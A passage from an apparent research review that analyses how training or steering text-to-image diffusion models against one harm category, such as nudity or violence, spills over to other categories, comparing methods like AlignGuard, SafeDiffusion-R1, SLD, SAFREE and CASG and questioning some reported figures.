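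Park and colleagues tested a similar idea on harmless pictures of things that look like blood. After using DUO to suppress violence, they had the model draw ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam. DUO altered these pictures less than ESD did, but another existing method, SPM, had a visual-change score as low as 0.11, against 0.18 for the milder version of DUO. Park and colleagues also warn that suppression could degrade harmless concepts that look too much like the target.

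### A pull toward pleasant scenes

All seven adapters may instead have learned roughly the same behavior, drawing more cheerful pictures. The training pairs in every category contrast an unpleasant picture with a very positive one, so a model can lower its loss on all of them by making pictures more cheerful. This would produce the nearly uniform results of the violence adapter.

Tests on harmless prompts fit this explanation, with AlignGuard making pictures that were slightly prettier but matched their prompts less well. Ruan and colleagues ran it on ordinary prompts from the Pick-a-Pic collection and scored the pictures with several automatic measures. ImageReward, which predicts how people would rate a picture made for a given prompt, fell from 0.161 to −0.106. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 27.5 to 25.9. A score for visual appeal rose from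 5.43 to 5.47. All three scores moved in the same directions on two other prompt collections. Ruan and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had a reason to find faults, but the rise in visual appeal doesn't help their case.

Liu and colleagues noticed something similar when 23 volunteers judged how well pictures matched harmless prompts. The volunteers slightly preferred AlignGuard to the original model, which the researchers attributed to the visually pleasing effects common in the safe training pictures. The volunteers and the automatic judges disagree about whether AlignGuard follows prompts better or worse, but a shift toward attractive pictures is compatible with both results. The shift can't be toward one stock scene, because Stable Diffusion 1.5's outputs were as varied after training as before.

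Liu and colleagues also trained DUO against violence and nudity separately. This is a useful comparison because the safe examples in the two sets of DUO pairs differ greatly. For violence, Park and colleagues paired prompts such as "a man, suffering" with prompts about comfort, enjoyment and peace, while for nudity they paired "naked" with "dressed".

| | Violence prompts | Sexual prompts | All CoProV2 prompts | FID |
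|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 69.77 |
| DUO against violence | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 76.87 |
| DUO against nudity | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 69.96 |

The violence adapter, which moved the model toward comfort and peace, reduced the overall rate by 53%, while the nudity adapter, which moved it toward clothes, reduced it by 27%. We would expect this difference from a general pull. But the comparison is imperfect, because the violence adapter also damaged the model more, as measured by FID, and the nudity adapter barely worked against nudity. It reduced violence more than nudity, and on I2P's sexual prompts the rate fell only from 0.41 to 0.39. Park and colleagues had reported that DUO blocked nearly 90% of attempts to extract nudity with adversarial prompts, so the retrained version may not have been a fair test.

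Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, retrained AlignGuard on pairs with more restrained rewrites. Their instructions were to replace the harmful element with something neutral and keep the background and style. The rate on CoProV2 fell only from 0.43 to 0.36. Less cheerful safe pictures may have weakened the effect, but using a different image generator, FLUX.1-dev, could by itself have made the training less effective.

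Other methods give some evidence that a general direction from harmful to safe exists. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) extracted one from paired safe and unsafe prompts in language models and used it to steer image generators, which substantially reduced unsafe output. To get finer control, the paper added a separate direction for each category. For each harm category, *PromptGuard* (2025) trained a short sequence of vectors to add to a prompt. Each sequence also reduced unsafe images in the categories it had not been trained on. Generalization was easiest for "disturbing" content, perhaps the vaguest category.

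When Liu and colleagues used a plain black image as the preferred picture in every pair, the rate still fell from 0.51 to 0.21, though FID worsened to 85.38. The effect of training a model away from harmful pictures may therefore spread across categories even without a pleasant alternative to train toward.

### Do the adapters recognize the prompts?

The same language model wrote the training and test captions, using the same instructions and list of concepts. An adapter might therefore have learned to recognize short, blunt, deliberately shocking captions and produce a harmless picture for any of them. That would also look like transfer between categories.

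The merged model reduced the rate less on human-written prompts. The reduction was 86% on CoProV2, but 69% on two sets of human-written prompts, I2P (from 0.36 to 0.11) and Unsafe Diffusion. Liu and colleagues also tested 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts that were not in CoProV2, presumably written in the same way as the originals. The rate fell by 85% on these prompts, from 0.41 to 0.06. New concepts therefore made almost no difference, and some of the very large falls in the matrix probably depend on the style of the captions.

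Most of the effect persists when the prompt style changes, though. Ruan and colleagues also tested AlignGuard on I2P, where the rate dropped from 35.5% to 13.2%. On the sexual prompts, the number of body parts NudeNet detected fell from 485 to 137. DUO provides separate evidence because its training used a handful of fixed phrases and no CoProV2 captions, and did not change the cross-attention layers. Training it against violence still nearly halved the rate on CoProV2's sexual prompts.

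All the tests of AlignGuard on human-written prompts used the merged model, which had trained on every category. They show that suppression carries over to a new style of prompt, but they don't show whether transfer between categories also carries over. Running the individual adapters on I2P would test this.

### What merging adds

Liu and colleagues devised a procedure called Co-Merge to combine the seven adapters into one. Each adapter consists of many small units that respond to a prompt with varying strength. Co-Merge runs 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over the categories, through the model with each adapter in turn. For each unit position, it counts how often each adapter has the strongest response and copies the unit from the adapter with the highest count.

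The merged adapter's average rate was 0.07, half the 0.14 average from choosing the best single adapter for each category. Liu and colleagues conclude that the adapters must have learned distinct concepts.

The adapters must differ in some way, because swapping parts between identical adapters would change nothing. But the differences need not correspond to types of harm. Each adapter was trained on different pictures, and Co-Merge keeps the units that respond most strongly, so the merged adapter might just apply the same general push more strongly.

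Two further tests support this simpler explanation. Co-Merge still reached 0.08 when its units were chosen with only 10 prompts, one or two per category, which is too few to reveal much about which units relate to which harm. TIES, an existing merging method that uses no prompts, reached 0.09, although FID worsened to 79.79. A better test would be to merge seven adapters trained on the same category from different random starting points. If they also reached 0.07, we would not need to assume that merging combines knowledge of separate harms.

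The joint adapter, trained on all seven categories together, would be a useful comparison, but its published results are inconsistent. Its average is printed as 0.16, while the seven cells average 0.20. No sensible weighting would explain the difference, because 0.16 is the lowest of the seven cells. If the cells are correct, training on all seven harms was slightly worse than training on one, since the single-category adapters average 0.18. That would be surprising if the model learned something from each category that it could not learn from the others.

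A table on the effect of β, the constant that keeps the model close to the original, raises a more serious problem. At the default β it gives a rate of 0.16 on CoProV2, where the main results give 0.07. Liu and colleagues may have used the joint adapter for this test, which would explain the match with the printed average. But if they retrained and merged all seven adapters, a second run lost nearly all the benefit of merging. The same table gives 0.16 on I2P, compared with 0.11 in the main results. The 0.13 measured by Ruan and colleagues falls between the two and doesn't settle the matter. (The text of the original paper puts the I2P rate at 0.08, which is actually the figure for SDXL.)

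Diffusion models can learn to treat harms separately when the training data require it. For their own method, Lei and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, each with a list of banned and allowed categories, and gave the model a description of the user as an extra input. If a user allowed violence, the violent picture became the preferred one for a violent prompt, so the model was penalized for removing too much. An AI judge passed only pictures that contained nothing from the user's banned categories and clearly showed any allowed content the prompt had requested. On SDXL, 68% of the method's pictures passed, compared with 19% for the unmodified model and 57% for AlignGuard with prompts rewritten for each user.

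This selectivity may make the model worse at suppressing harms it wasn't trained on. Lei and colleagues' model produced unsafe pictures 35% of the time for harmful concepts left out of the training, compared with 12% for concepts it had trained on. AlignGuard, whose training never rewarded keeping any kind of harm, showed no such gap.

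## Reinforcement learning on nudity prompts alone

AlignGuard trained its adapters on fixed pairs of images, in which the safe image was often cheerful as well as harmless. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) used no pairs. During training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images for about 1,900 prompts about nudity and more than 7,100 harmless prompts, and a scoring rule rewarded the better images. After training, the inappropriate rate fell from 46.3% to 17.3% on I2P's violence prompts and from 47.9% to 15.9% on its self-harm prompts.

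Training on nudity prompts alone reduced violence by 63%, more than ESD or AlignGuard's sexual adapter did, though the prompts and detectors differed. But the scoring rule was based on phrases that mentioned violence. A second version without those phrases removed nudity just as well but reduced violence only half as much.

### A reward made from phrases

The rewards come from HPSv2, a model that is related to CLIP and predicts which pictures people prefer. Its picture and text vectors all have length 1. For a harmless prompt, the reward is the dot product of the picture's vector and the prompt's vector, which is higher when the picture matches the prompt better. The same reward would encourage nudity when the prompt asks for it, so Kumar and colleagues change the target vector for those prompts.

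Before training, they take a few phrases that describe safe pictures and a few that describe unsafe ones, and compute a safety direction v:

v = (mean vector of safe phrases − mean vector of unsafe phrases), scaled to length 1

A prompt counts as unsafe if the dot product of its vector z with v is negative. The program then shifts the prompt's vector toward safety:

z′ = (z + 0.5 × v), scaled to length 1

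The reward is the dot product of the picture's vector and z′. The image model itself still receives the original prompt.

In a two-dimensional example, the first number stands for safety and the second for everything else in the scene, so v is (1, 0). A prompt for a nude on a beach might have the vector (−0.6, 0.8). Adding half of v gives (−0.1, 0.8), or (−0.12, 0.99) after scaling. This shift lowers the score of a picture that matches the original prompt exactly from 1.00 to 0.87. It raises the score of a picture of the same beach without the nudity, at (0, 1), from 0.80 to 0.99, so training now favors that picture. A picture much further to the safe side, at (0.6, 0.8), scores only 0.72 because it is too far from the prompt.

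The paper's pseudocode leaves out the check for unsafe prompts, so it shifts every prompt. If the actual training did the same, the harmless prompts also pulled the model toward what the safe phrases describe.

### Ranking pictures of the same prompt

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which came from work on language models. For each prompt, the current model draws 16 pictures from the same starting noise. They turn out differently because the program adds a little fresh noise at every step. GRPO then compares each picture with the rest of its group:

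advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four pictures receive rewards of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the above-average pictures more likely and the steps that produced the others less likely. Tight limits keep each update small, and a penalty discourages large changes from the model's earlier behavior.

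Comparing pictures within a group keeps the harmless and nudity prompts in balance. Harmless prompts typically earned rewards of 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit pictures earned less than 0.08 against the shifted target. According to Kumar and colleagues, the nudity prompts would have dominated training and caused overcorrection if raw rewards had been used.

Training on nudity prompts alone also restricts what the model can learn directly about violence. If none of the 16 pictures for a nudity prompt contains a weapon, GRPO cannot penalize weapons directly. It can still favor a picture with softer light or a friendlier face if that picture is closer to the shifted target. Any effect on violence has to come from features like these or from changes that spread through the weights. Such spread is plausible because, according to the supplement, all the attention layers, including self-attention,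 have rank-4 LoRA adapters.

### Equal nudity, unequal transfer

Kumar and colleagues trained a variant on the same kinds of prompts but replaced the safe phrases with a single full stop, which serves as an empty prompt. Its safety direction therefore points away from sexual content without pointing toward any specific safe content. The table compares the two models' rates on I2P, given as percentages and measured with Q16 alone, without NudeNet.

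| Category | Original | Main model | Transfer ratio | No safe phrases | Transfer ratio | Gap between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual (trained) | 60.2 | 11.6 | – | 27.2 | – | 15.6 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.3 | 0.78 | 32.0 | 0.56 | 14.7 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.9 | 0.83 | 36.8 | 0.42 | 21.0 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.6 | 0.93 | 26.2 | 1.02 | 11.6 |
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.0 | 0.79 | 30.7 | 0.56 | 14.7 |
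| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.1 | 0.41 | 39.6 | −0.10 | 14.4 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.0 | 0.43 | 40.4 | −0.02 | 14.4 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 18.1 | – | 33.4 | – | 15.4 |

NudeNet detects 646 exposed body parts in the original model's I2P pictures, 31 in the main model's and 15 in the variant's. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the variant suppresses nudity more aggressively but generalizes less well to other harms.

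The breakdown by body part doesn't support the first half of that. Feet, bellies and armpits account for 27 of the main model's 31 detections and 12 of the variant's 15. If we count only breasts, genitals and buttocks, the original model has 304 detections, the main model 4 and the variant 3. The main model and the variant both removed almost all explicit nudity, and neither was noticeably better at it.

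Yet violence fell by 63% in the main model and by 31% in the variant. Harassment and illegal activity fell by about a third in the main model but rose slightly in the variant. Those two rises are probably noise, since with one picture per prompt and around 700 prompts per category, each rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points. The variant had practically eliminated nudity without measurably changing harassment or illegal activity.

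So removing more nudity doesn't by itself increase transfer. The comparison also avoids the problem of vanished nude figures that affected the ESD results. Here the figures disappeared from both models' pictures, which should have lowered both violence scores by about the same amount. Their absence therefore can't explain why the main model's rate is a further 15 points lower.

Q16 also rates the variant as much worse on sexual prompts, at 27.2% against 11.6%. The variant's pictures show almost no explicit nudity, so something else in them must be triggering Q16. This makes the Q16 rate a doubtful measure of how well the training suppressed nudity, and the transfer ratios in the table divide by it. Dividing by NudeNet's count instead lowers the ratio for violence to 0.66 for the main model and 0.32 for the variant. All these ratios assume that the original model's row is comparable with the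 others, but the gap between the two trained models does not depend on that row.

### The phrases that mentioned violence

The three unsafe phrases listed in the supplement are all sexual, such as "pornographic material". The five safe ones are "a safe" (apparently missing a word), "appropriate image", "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". Violence was therefore part of the reward, so the main model's 63% fall was not measured on a held-out harm. Gore also appears in many shocking and self-harm pictures. None of the phrases mentions hate, harassment or illegal activity, but "wholesome" and "appropriate" would exclude most examples of all three.

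Adding the safe phrases lowered the violence rate by 14.7 points, and it lowered the rates for hate, harassment and illegal activity by nearly the same amount (last column of the table). A general pull toward wholesome pictures would explain these similar drops much better than the specific words "non-violent", "gore" and "weapons" would. CLIP-style text encoders are also known to be bad at negation, so "no gore" may have a vector close to that of "gore". AlignGuard's adapters may have learned a similar pull toward wholesome pictures, and the transfer ratios for violence are close, at 0.76 for its sexual adapter and 0.78 here.

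There is some doubt about which phrases the main model used. The supplement assigns the short lists to the main experiments, but the *SafeDiffusion-R1* model card, published with the weights, gives 25 safe and 20 unsafe phrases for the main checkpoint. The longer safe list adds everyday descriptions to the original five, including "a cheerful, friendly photo", "a peaceful outdoor landscape" and "a cute animal photo". Training toward those would make a general pull toward pleasant scenes even less surprising. However, the paper also reports that a run with expanded phrase lists scored just 10.8% on GenEval, a test of harmless prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 47.8% that the model card gives for the main checkpoint. The safe phrases mention violence in either case, but if the model card is right, the two models in the table also differ in their unsafe phrases.

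The paper is also unclear about which training prompts produced its headline results, though they were probably the nudity and compositional prompts. In discussing its ablations, the paper calls "prompt-level safety scaling" its primary choice. A run with nearly that name used more than 30,000 prompts from AlignGuard's data, which cover harassment, shocking content and other harms. If the headline results came from that run, the model was trained on those other harms directly. But that run scored 48.8% on GenEval, and the headline score is 47.8%, which the paper attributes to nudity and compositional prompts.

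The variant without safe phrases is therefore the better test of transfer from nudity. Its prompts and phrases named no harm other than nudity, yet violence still fell by 31%. Its transfer ratio of 0.32 to 0.56 is above the 0.13 to 0.26 for ESD at its weakest setting, although the disappearance of nude figures could account for part of the fall in violence. A next experiment could restore the safe phrases but restrict them to clothing, such as "a fully dressed person". If violence again fell by 63%, any safe target would apparently be enough to produce the larger fall. A fall closer to 31% would mean that the extra transfer came from asking for wholesome pictures.

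### Better composition, worse FID

The main model's drop in violence does not appear to come from general damage, because its accuracy on GenEval rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. GenEval tests whether a model draws the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. Most of the gain came from drawing two objects together, where accuracy rose from 39.7% to 61.4%. Counting accuracy fell slightly, from 31.6% to 30.0%.

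Much of this gain comes from practice, since the 7,100 harmless training prompts closely resemble GenEval's. A more informative run, which used only the nudity prompts, scored 44.1%, two points above the original model. The test used 2,212 pictures, giving a standard error of about one point. The small gain may not be real, but training on the nudity prompts alone evidently did not damage composition. GenEval doesn't measure whether a prompt for a battle still produces a battle with less blood, or an unrelated scene instead.

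FID on everyday captions worsened considerably, from 37.4 to 52.3. ESD scored 40.7 in the same test, and the variant scored 48.5. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on the model's own pictures, which differ from the photographs that FID uses as a reference. A shift toward tidy, wholesome pictures would also raise FID, and both explanations could be true.

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found the opposite combination in DES, a method that retrains the text encoder. DES improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23, but its pictures scored 6.2% worse on questions about the objects, counts and relationships in the prompt, and 13.0% worse when the prompt was about food. A test like GenEval is therefore a better check for damage than FID.

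One of the failed rewards in *SafeDiffusion-R1* was the negative of the match between the picture and a nudity prompt, in a run that used no harmless prompts. NudeNet's mean unsafe score on nudity prompts dropped from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID worsened from 90.9 to 167.5 on the set of prompts used for this comparison, and the model collapsed into blurred, structureless pictures that matched no prompt. The shifted reward achieved a lower unsafe score, 0.002, with an FID of 98.5.

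### Held-out harms in other reward-trained models

We can learn little about transfer from other recent work on reward and preference training, often because nobody scored the other harms. In *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a reward equal to one minus a public detector's estimate of the probability of unsafe content. The training prompts were captions of pictures from a dataset of pornographic, suggestive and neutral images. A second network, the critic, predicted the final reward from half-finished pictures, which made the training signal less noisy.

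On I2P, the trained model's pictures contained 40 exposed body parts, compared with 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Vysotskyi and colleagues reported no results for violence or the other harms. Scoring their I2P pictures for those harms would be a good test, because their reward has no list of safe phrases that could pull the model toward wholesome scenes. They would first need to check that the detector doesn't react to gore.

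*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) covers faster models that need few denoising steps. Its nudity experiments use I2P and several sets of adversarial prompts, but the safety score is again the percentage reduction in the number of body parts NudeNet detects.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) measured a broad range of harms but also trained on all of them. It kept the image model frozen and used reinforcement learning to train a small controller that sets, every few denoising steps, how strongly to push the image away from unsafe content. The training set contained 200 prompts from each of the seven I2P categories. On new I2P prompts, the controller cut the unsafe rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.41 to 0.21. Training the same controller on the 200 sexual prompts alone would show how much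 of that reduction depends on examples of the other six harms.

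## Steering away from one harm and measuring another

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, measured spillover without training anything. They steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from one category of harm during generation and recorded how often sexual and violent prompts produced harmful images. Steering away from sexual content halved the rate on violent prompts, from 52.8% to 26.4%. Steering away from violence lowered the rate on sexual prompts less, from 67.2% to 59.4%, and steering away from hate raised it to 72.4%.

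Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so these results don't directly show what training would do. They are still relevant because they isolate the direction that the model associates with each harm, and some training methods use such directions as targets. ESD trains a model toward the reverse of its own "nudity" direction, and *SafeDiffusion-R1* bases its reward on a safety direction among text vectors. If the directions for two harms oppose each other, training against one could make the other more common.

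### Two ways to steer

Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, is the steering method of Schramowski and colleagues. At each denoising step, it subtracts a push toward a text describing the harm from the usual push toward the prompt:

guided noise = ε(no text) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no text) − w × (ε(harm) − ε(no text))]

SLD sets the weight w separately for each number in the grid. The weight is 0 where the prediction with the prompt exceeds the prediction with the harm text by more than a threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the difference between the two, up to a cap of 1. Suppose the predictions at one point are 0.20 with no text, 0.30 with the prompt and 0.28 with the harm text. At s = 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.95, while SLD with w = 1 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.35. A momentum term also carries over part of the earlier corrections, which can double a correction that keeps the same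 direction.

Xiang and colleagues used SLD's strongest setting in their main comparison, and presumably in these tests too. That setting has no warm-up steps, and nearly every point in the grid satisfies its threshold of 1.0, so it pushes almost the whole picture away from the harm, whether or not the prompt was leading there. The medium setting, with a threshold of 0.01, would have left the point in the example alone.

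Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, changed the prompt's text vectors instead. Their method has four main steps:

1. Encode phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". All the vectors that can be made by adding multiples of these form the harm subspace.
2. Leave out each word of the prompt in turn, average the remaining vectors and measure their distance from the harm subspace. If leaving out a word makes this distance more than 1% longer than the average for the other words, flag that word.
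3. Remove the part of each flagged word's vector that lies in the harm subspace. Then project the result onto the space formed by the prompt's own vectors, so that it stays close to the original request.
4. Use the filtered text for between five and nine denoising steps, depending on how much the filtering changed the prompt, and the original text for the rest.

SAFREE also adjusts some of the coarse features of the picture as it forms.

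### Nudity and violence in both directions

For the main test, Xiang and colleagues took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark designed for video generators. They ran SLD with the words for one, two, or all seven harm categories. The full list was the same 20 words and phrases that Schramowski and colleagues had used. They checked the sexual prompts' images with NudeNet and the violent prompts' images with Q16, so the two columns below are not on the same scale.

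| Steered away from | Harmful on sexual prompts | Harmful on violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

The transfer ratio is 0.53 from sexual content to violence, but only 0.13 in the other direction. AlignGuard's trained adapters transferred almost equally in both directions.

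If each prompt produced one picture, rates near the middle of the scale have a standard error of about two percentage points. In that case, the fall from 67.2% to 59.4% is probably real. The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% is less certain because it is 1.8 times the standard error of the difference.

Steering away from illegal activity reduced harm on violent prompts more than steering away from sexual content did. A longer list that the researchers also tested includes "weapons" under illegal activity, which may explain the difference. When they used only the phrase "illegal activity", the harm rate on violent prompts was 34.6% instead of 18.6%.

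General damage to the pictures could explain some of the transfer to violence, because a picture that no longer follows a violent prompt is more likely to look harmless. Every list lowered the rate on violent prompts by at least a third, even the one for hate. At its strongest setting, SLD also makes ordinary pictures match their captions less well. With the full list, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.43 to 29.22. Yoon and colleagues found that the same setting lowered TIFA, a score based on questions about the caption's content, from 0.803 to 0.720.

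But if steering simply made pictures follow their prompts less closely, steering away from hate or illegal activity should also have reduced nudity on sexual prompts, and it barely did. A useful control would be to steer away from a harmless word, such as "bicycle", at the same strength. If that also lowered the rate on violent prompts to about 35%, only the further drop to 26.4% could be attributed to the sexual direction.

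### Opposition and dilution

Xiang and colleagues use the term "harmful conflict" for interference between the directions of different harm categories. It can take two forms.

Suppose the direction for sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (−0.2, 0.98). Both have length 1, and the angle between them is slightly more than 90°. Steering away from hate subtracts its vector, which moves the picture by (0.2, −0.98). The first number is positive, so the picture becomes slightly more sexual. An angle like this could produce the rise to 72.4%.

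If the program steers away from the average of the two directions, (0.4, 0.49), the push away from sexual content falls from 1 to 0.4. Most of this loss comes from dilution, and the rest from cancellation. Even if hate were at right angles to sexual content, at (0, 1), the push would be only 0.5. Averaging seven directions at right angles to one another would leave each with a seventh of its strength. A long list can therefore protect poorly even if none of its directions oppose each other.

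This could explain why steering away from all the categories at once left 48.8% of images harmful on sexual prompts, against 3.2% for steering away from the matching category alone. But the example also predicts equal transfer ratios for violence and sexual content, because the angle between two directions is the same whichever one you start from. The measured ratios were 0.53 and 0.13. The difference must come from something else, such as the prompts, the detectors or how the model responds to steering.

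Combining categories can also help. Steering away from hate and sexual content together left 20.4% of images from violent prompts harmful, a smaller share than steering away from either one alone. SLD gives the whole list to the text encoder as a single text and gets one noise prediction back, rather than averaging vectors, so the outcome depends on how the encoder and the image model handle a list of 20 words and phrases.

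To show directly that the seven directions conflict, Xiang and colleagues plotted them using principal component analysis, which reduces large vectors to the few dimensions in which they differ most. Some pointed in opposite directions, and their arrangement changed during denoising. This is weak evidence, because the analysis normally begins by subtracting the average vector from each one. The resulting vectors add up to zero, so some must point away from others even if all the originals were closely aligned.

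A second measurement is more convincing. The researchers calculated how much of each category's direction remained in the direction for the full list, using a ratio equal to the cosine similarity between the two. On sexual prompts, this ratio was notably low for the sexual direction. That fits the poor protection against nudity, but the other categories could have lowered the ratio just as easily by diluting the sexual direction as by opposing it.

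### Is there a shared direction for harm?

In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured how much the seven harm categories overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors. They took 30 words or phrases for each category, found the main directions in which each set varied, and scored the overlap between pairs of categories from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Pairs of harm categories averaged 0.028, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and well below the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. By this measure, the harm categories are nearly at right angles, which favors dilution over opposition.

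However, the researchers centered the vectors for this test, probably by subtracting each category's average. That would also have removed any direction shared by all the category's words, including a general direction for harm. In another test, a linear classifier trained to separate harmful words from unrelated harmless ones identified 94.5% of the harmful words it had not seen in training, so something in the text vectors does distinguish harmful words from ordinary ones. But the classifier also flagged 27% of harmless words from related subjects, such as combat sports and medical emergencies, compared with 3.4% of unrelated harmless words.

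Removing a general direction may do little to reduce unsafe images. *No Safe Dose* (2026) subtracted the average text vector of 400 safe prompts from that of 400 unsafe ones and removed the resulting direction during generation. The share of unsafe images was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, with margins of about 1.1 points. Removing a random direction gave 15.4%. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* had reported large reductions from steering along a general direction, but it added a push toward safety, which is a different intervention from deleting one component of the text.

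Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, had more success in carrying safety features from one harm to another. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's internal activity using a small number of active features, on six I2P categories. They then kept the part that detects the features and used examples of sexual content to adjust the part that turns them back into activity. On sexual prompts, the share of unsafe images fell from 16.5% to 8.0% for FLUX.1 Dev and from 29.6% to 16.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Sexual content was not truly held out, since the adjustment used examples of it, but the features learned from the other six categories were evidently useful for it.

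### Other words, another method and a newer model

Xiang and colleagues repeated their experiment with two other word lists. The coarse list had only the seven category names, and the detailed list had six terms per category, 42 in all. They also tried SAFREE in place of SLD and ran a test, presumably with SLD, on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer.

| Test | Transfer ratio, sexual content to violence | Transfer ratio, violence to sexual content | Sexual prompts, steered from hate (change in points) | Sexual prompts, steered from sexual content | Sexual prompts, steered from all seven |
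|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, original list | 0.53 | 0.13 | +5.2 | 3.2% | 48.8% |
| SLD, coarse list | 0.42 | 0.66 | +5.5 | 12.2% | 42.9% |
| SLD, detailed list | 0.56 | 0.15 | +0.2 | 2.8% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 0.67 | −0.04 | +5.4 | 32.6% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.8 | 7.8% | 18.2% |

The most consistent result is that steering away from all seven categories left more nudity than steering away from sexual content alone, at least 1.9 times as much in every test. The gap depended heavily on the wording. The full coarse list left a nudity rate of 42.9% and the full detailed list left 25.8%, even though sexual terms make up one-seventh of each.

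Suppressing sexual content also reduced harm on violent prompts every time, with a ratio between 0.40 and 0.67. The reverse effect varied far more. With the coarse list, steering away from the single word "violence" cut the rate on sexual prompts from 67.2% to 32.9%, so transfer was stronger from violence to sexual content than in the other direction. On Stable Diffusion 3, the ratios for the two directions were almost equal. The asymmetry in the main test is therefore not a general property of nudity and violence in image models.

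The coarse-list result of 32.9% isn't a possible rate for 500 images. Each image counts for 0.2 percentage points, so the nearest possible rates are 32.8% and 33.0%. Some images may be missing, but that would hardly explain a difference of more than 26 points from the original list.

The rise in nudity from steering away from hate is the least secure finding. It disappeared with the detailed list and on Stable Diffusion 3. The coarse list doesn't independently confirm it, since both that list and the original probably represented this category with just the word "hate". SAFREE produced a similar rise, but Xue and colleagues found that it can increase harm of all kinds. Adding it to FLUX.1 Dev raised the share of unsafe I2P images from 24.7% to 30.1%, with increases in all seven categories, though on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it lowered the share from 45.7% to 36.8%.

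### Steering from one category at a time

Xiang and colleagues address this by choosing a single harm category at every denoising step. Their method, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), computes the push toward each of the seven harms and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the push toward the prompt. It then runs SLD using only that category's words. The choice can change as the picture forms. With SAFREE, CASG picks the category whose subspace contains the largest part of the prompt's vector.

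The table gives the share of harmful images on four sets of prompts, as judged by NudeNet and Q16 together.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% |
| SLD, full list | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| SAFREE, full list | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% |

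CASG left SLD's FID and CLIP score on everyday captions almost unchanged, so its reduction in harm is unlikely to come from additional damage to image generation in general. On I2P, harm fell relative to ordinary SLD by 61% in the sexual category, 14% in violence and only 1% in harassment. Including sexual content in a long list of harms had apparently weakened its suppression more than that of the other categories.

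Better wording can achieve much of the same gain. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the words in the full list with synonyms, ordinary SLD's rate on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25.2% to 14.8%, two-thirds of the improvement that CASG had made. Adding CASG to the synonym list lowered the rate only to 10.6%. They also had GPT-4o choose one category from the prompt before generation began. The rate was then 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench, close to CASG's result, but 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, worse than with the full list. The researchers blame ambiguous prompts and the inability to change category partway through. CASG checks all seven categories at every step, which raised SLD's time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds.

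Steering away from a single category of harm is risky if it is the wrong category. Park, Lee and Shim tested CASG on Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts designed to get nudity past a model's defenses. With no protection, the prompts succeeded 80% of the time. Adding CASG lowered their success rate against SLD from 65% to 48%, but raised it against SAFREE from 28% to 72%. Misidentified categories would explain the increase, because in Xiang and colleagues' own tests SAFREE did nothing against nudity when it used the words for another harm.

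Park, Lee and Shim were promoting a competing method, CALM. It pairs each harmful phrase with a harmless counterpart and moves the prompt toward the harmless side. CALM can correct for several categories at once, and attacks against it succeeded only 8% of the time. In a small test with 30 prompts per trial, raising the limit on categories corrected at once from three to all seven did not change the attacks' success rate. Several corrections can therefore work together if the program computes them separately instead of merging them into one text.

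Another recent method changes how strongly to steer instead of which harm to steer from. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes a program that chooses at each step between a full correction, a milder one and no added correction. The program reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks on SLD from 48% to 9%, but the attack prompts test only nudity, so the result doesn't measure transfer.

### After training, the directions change

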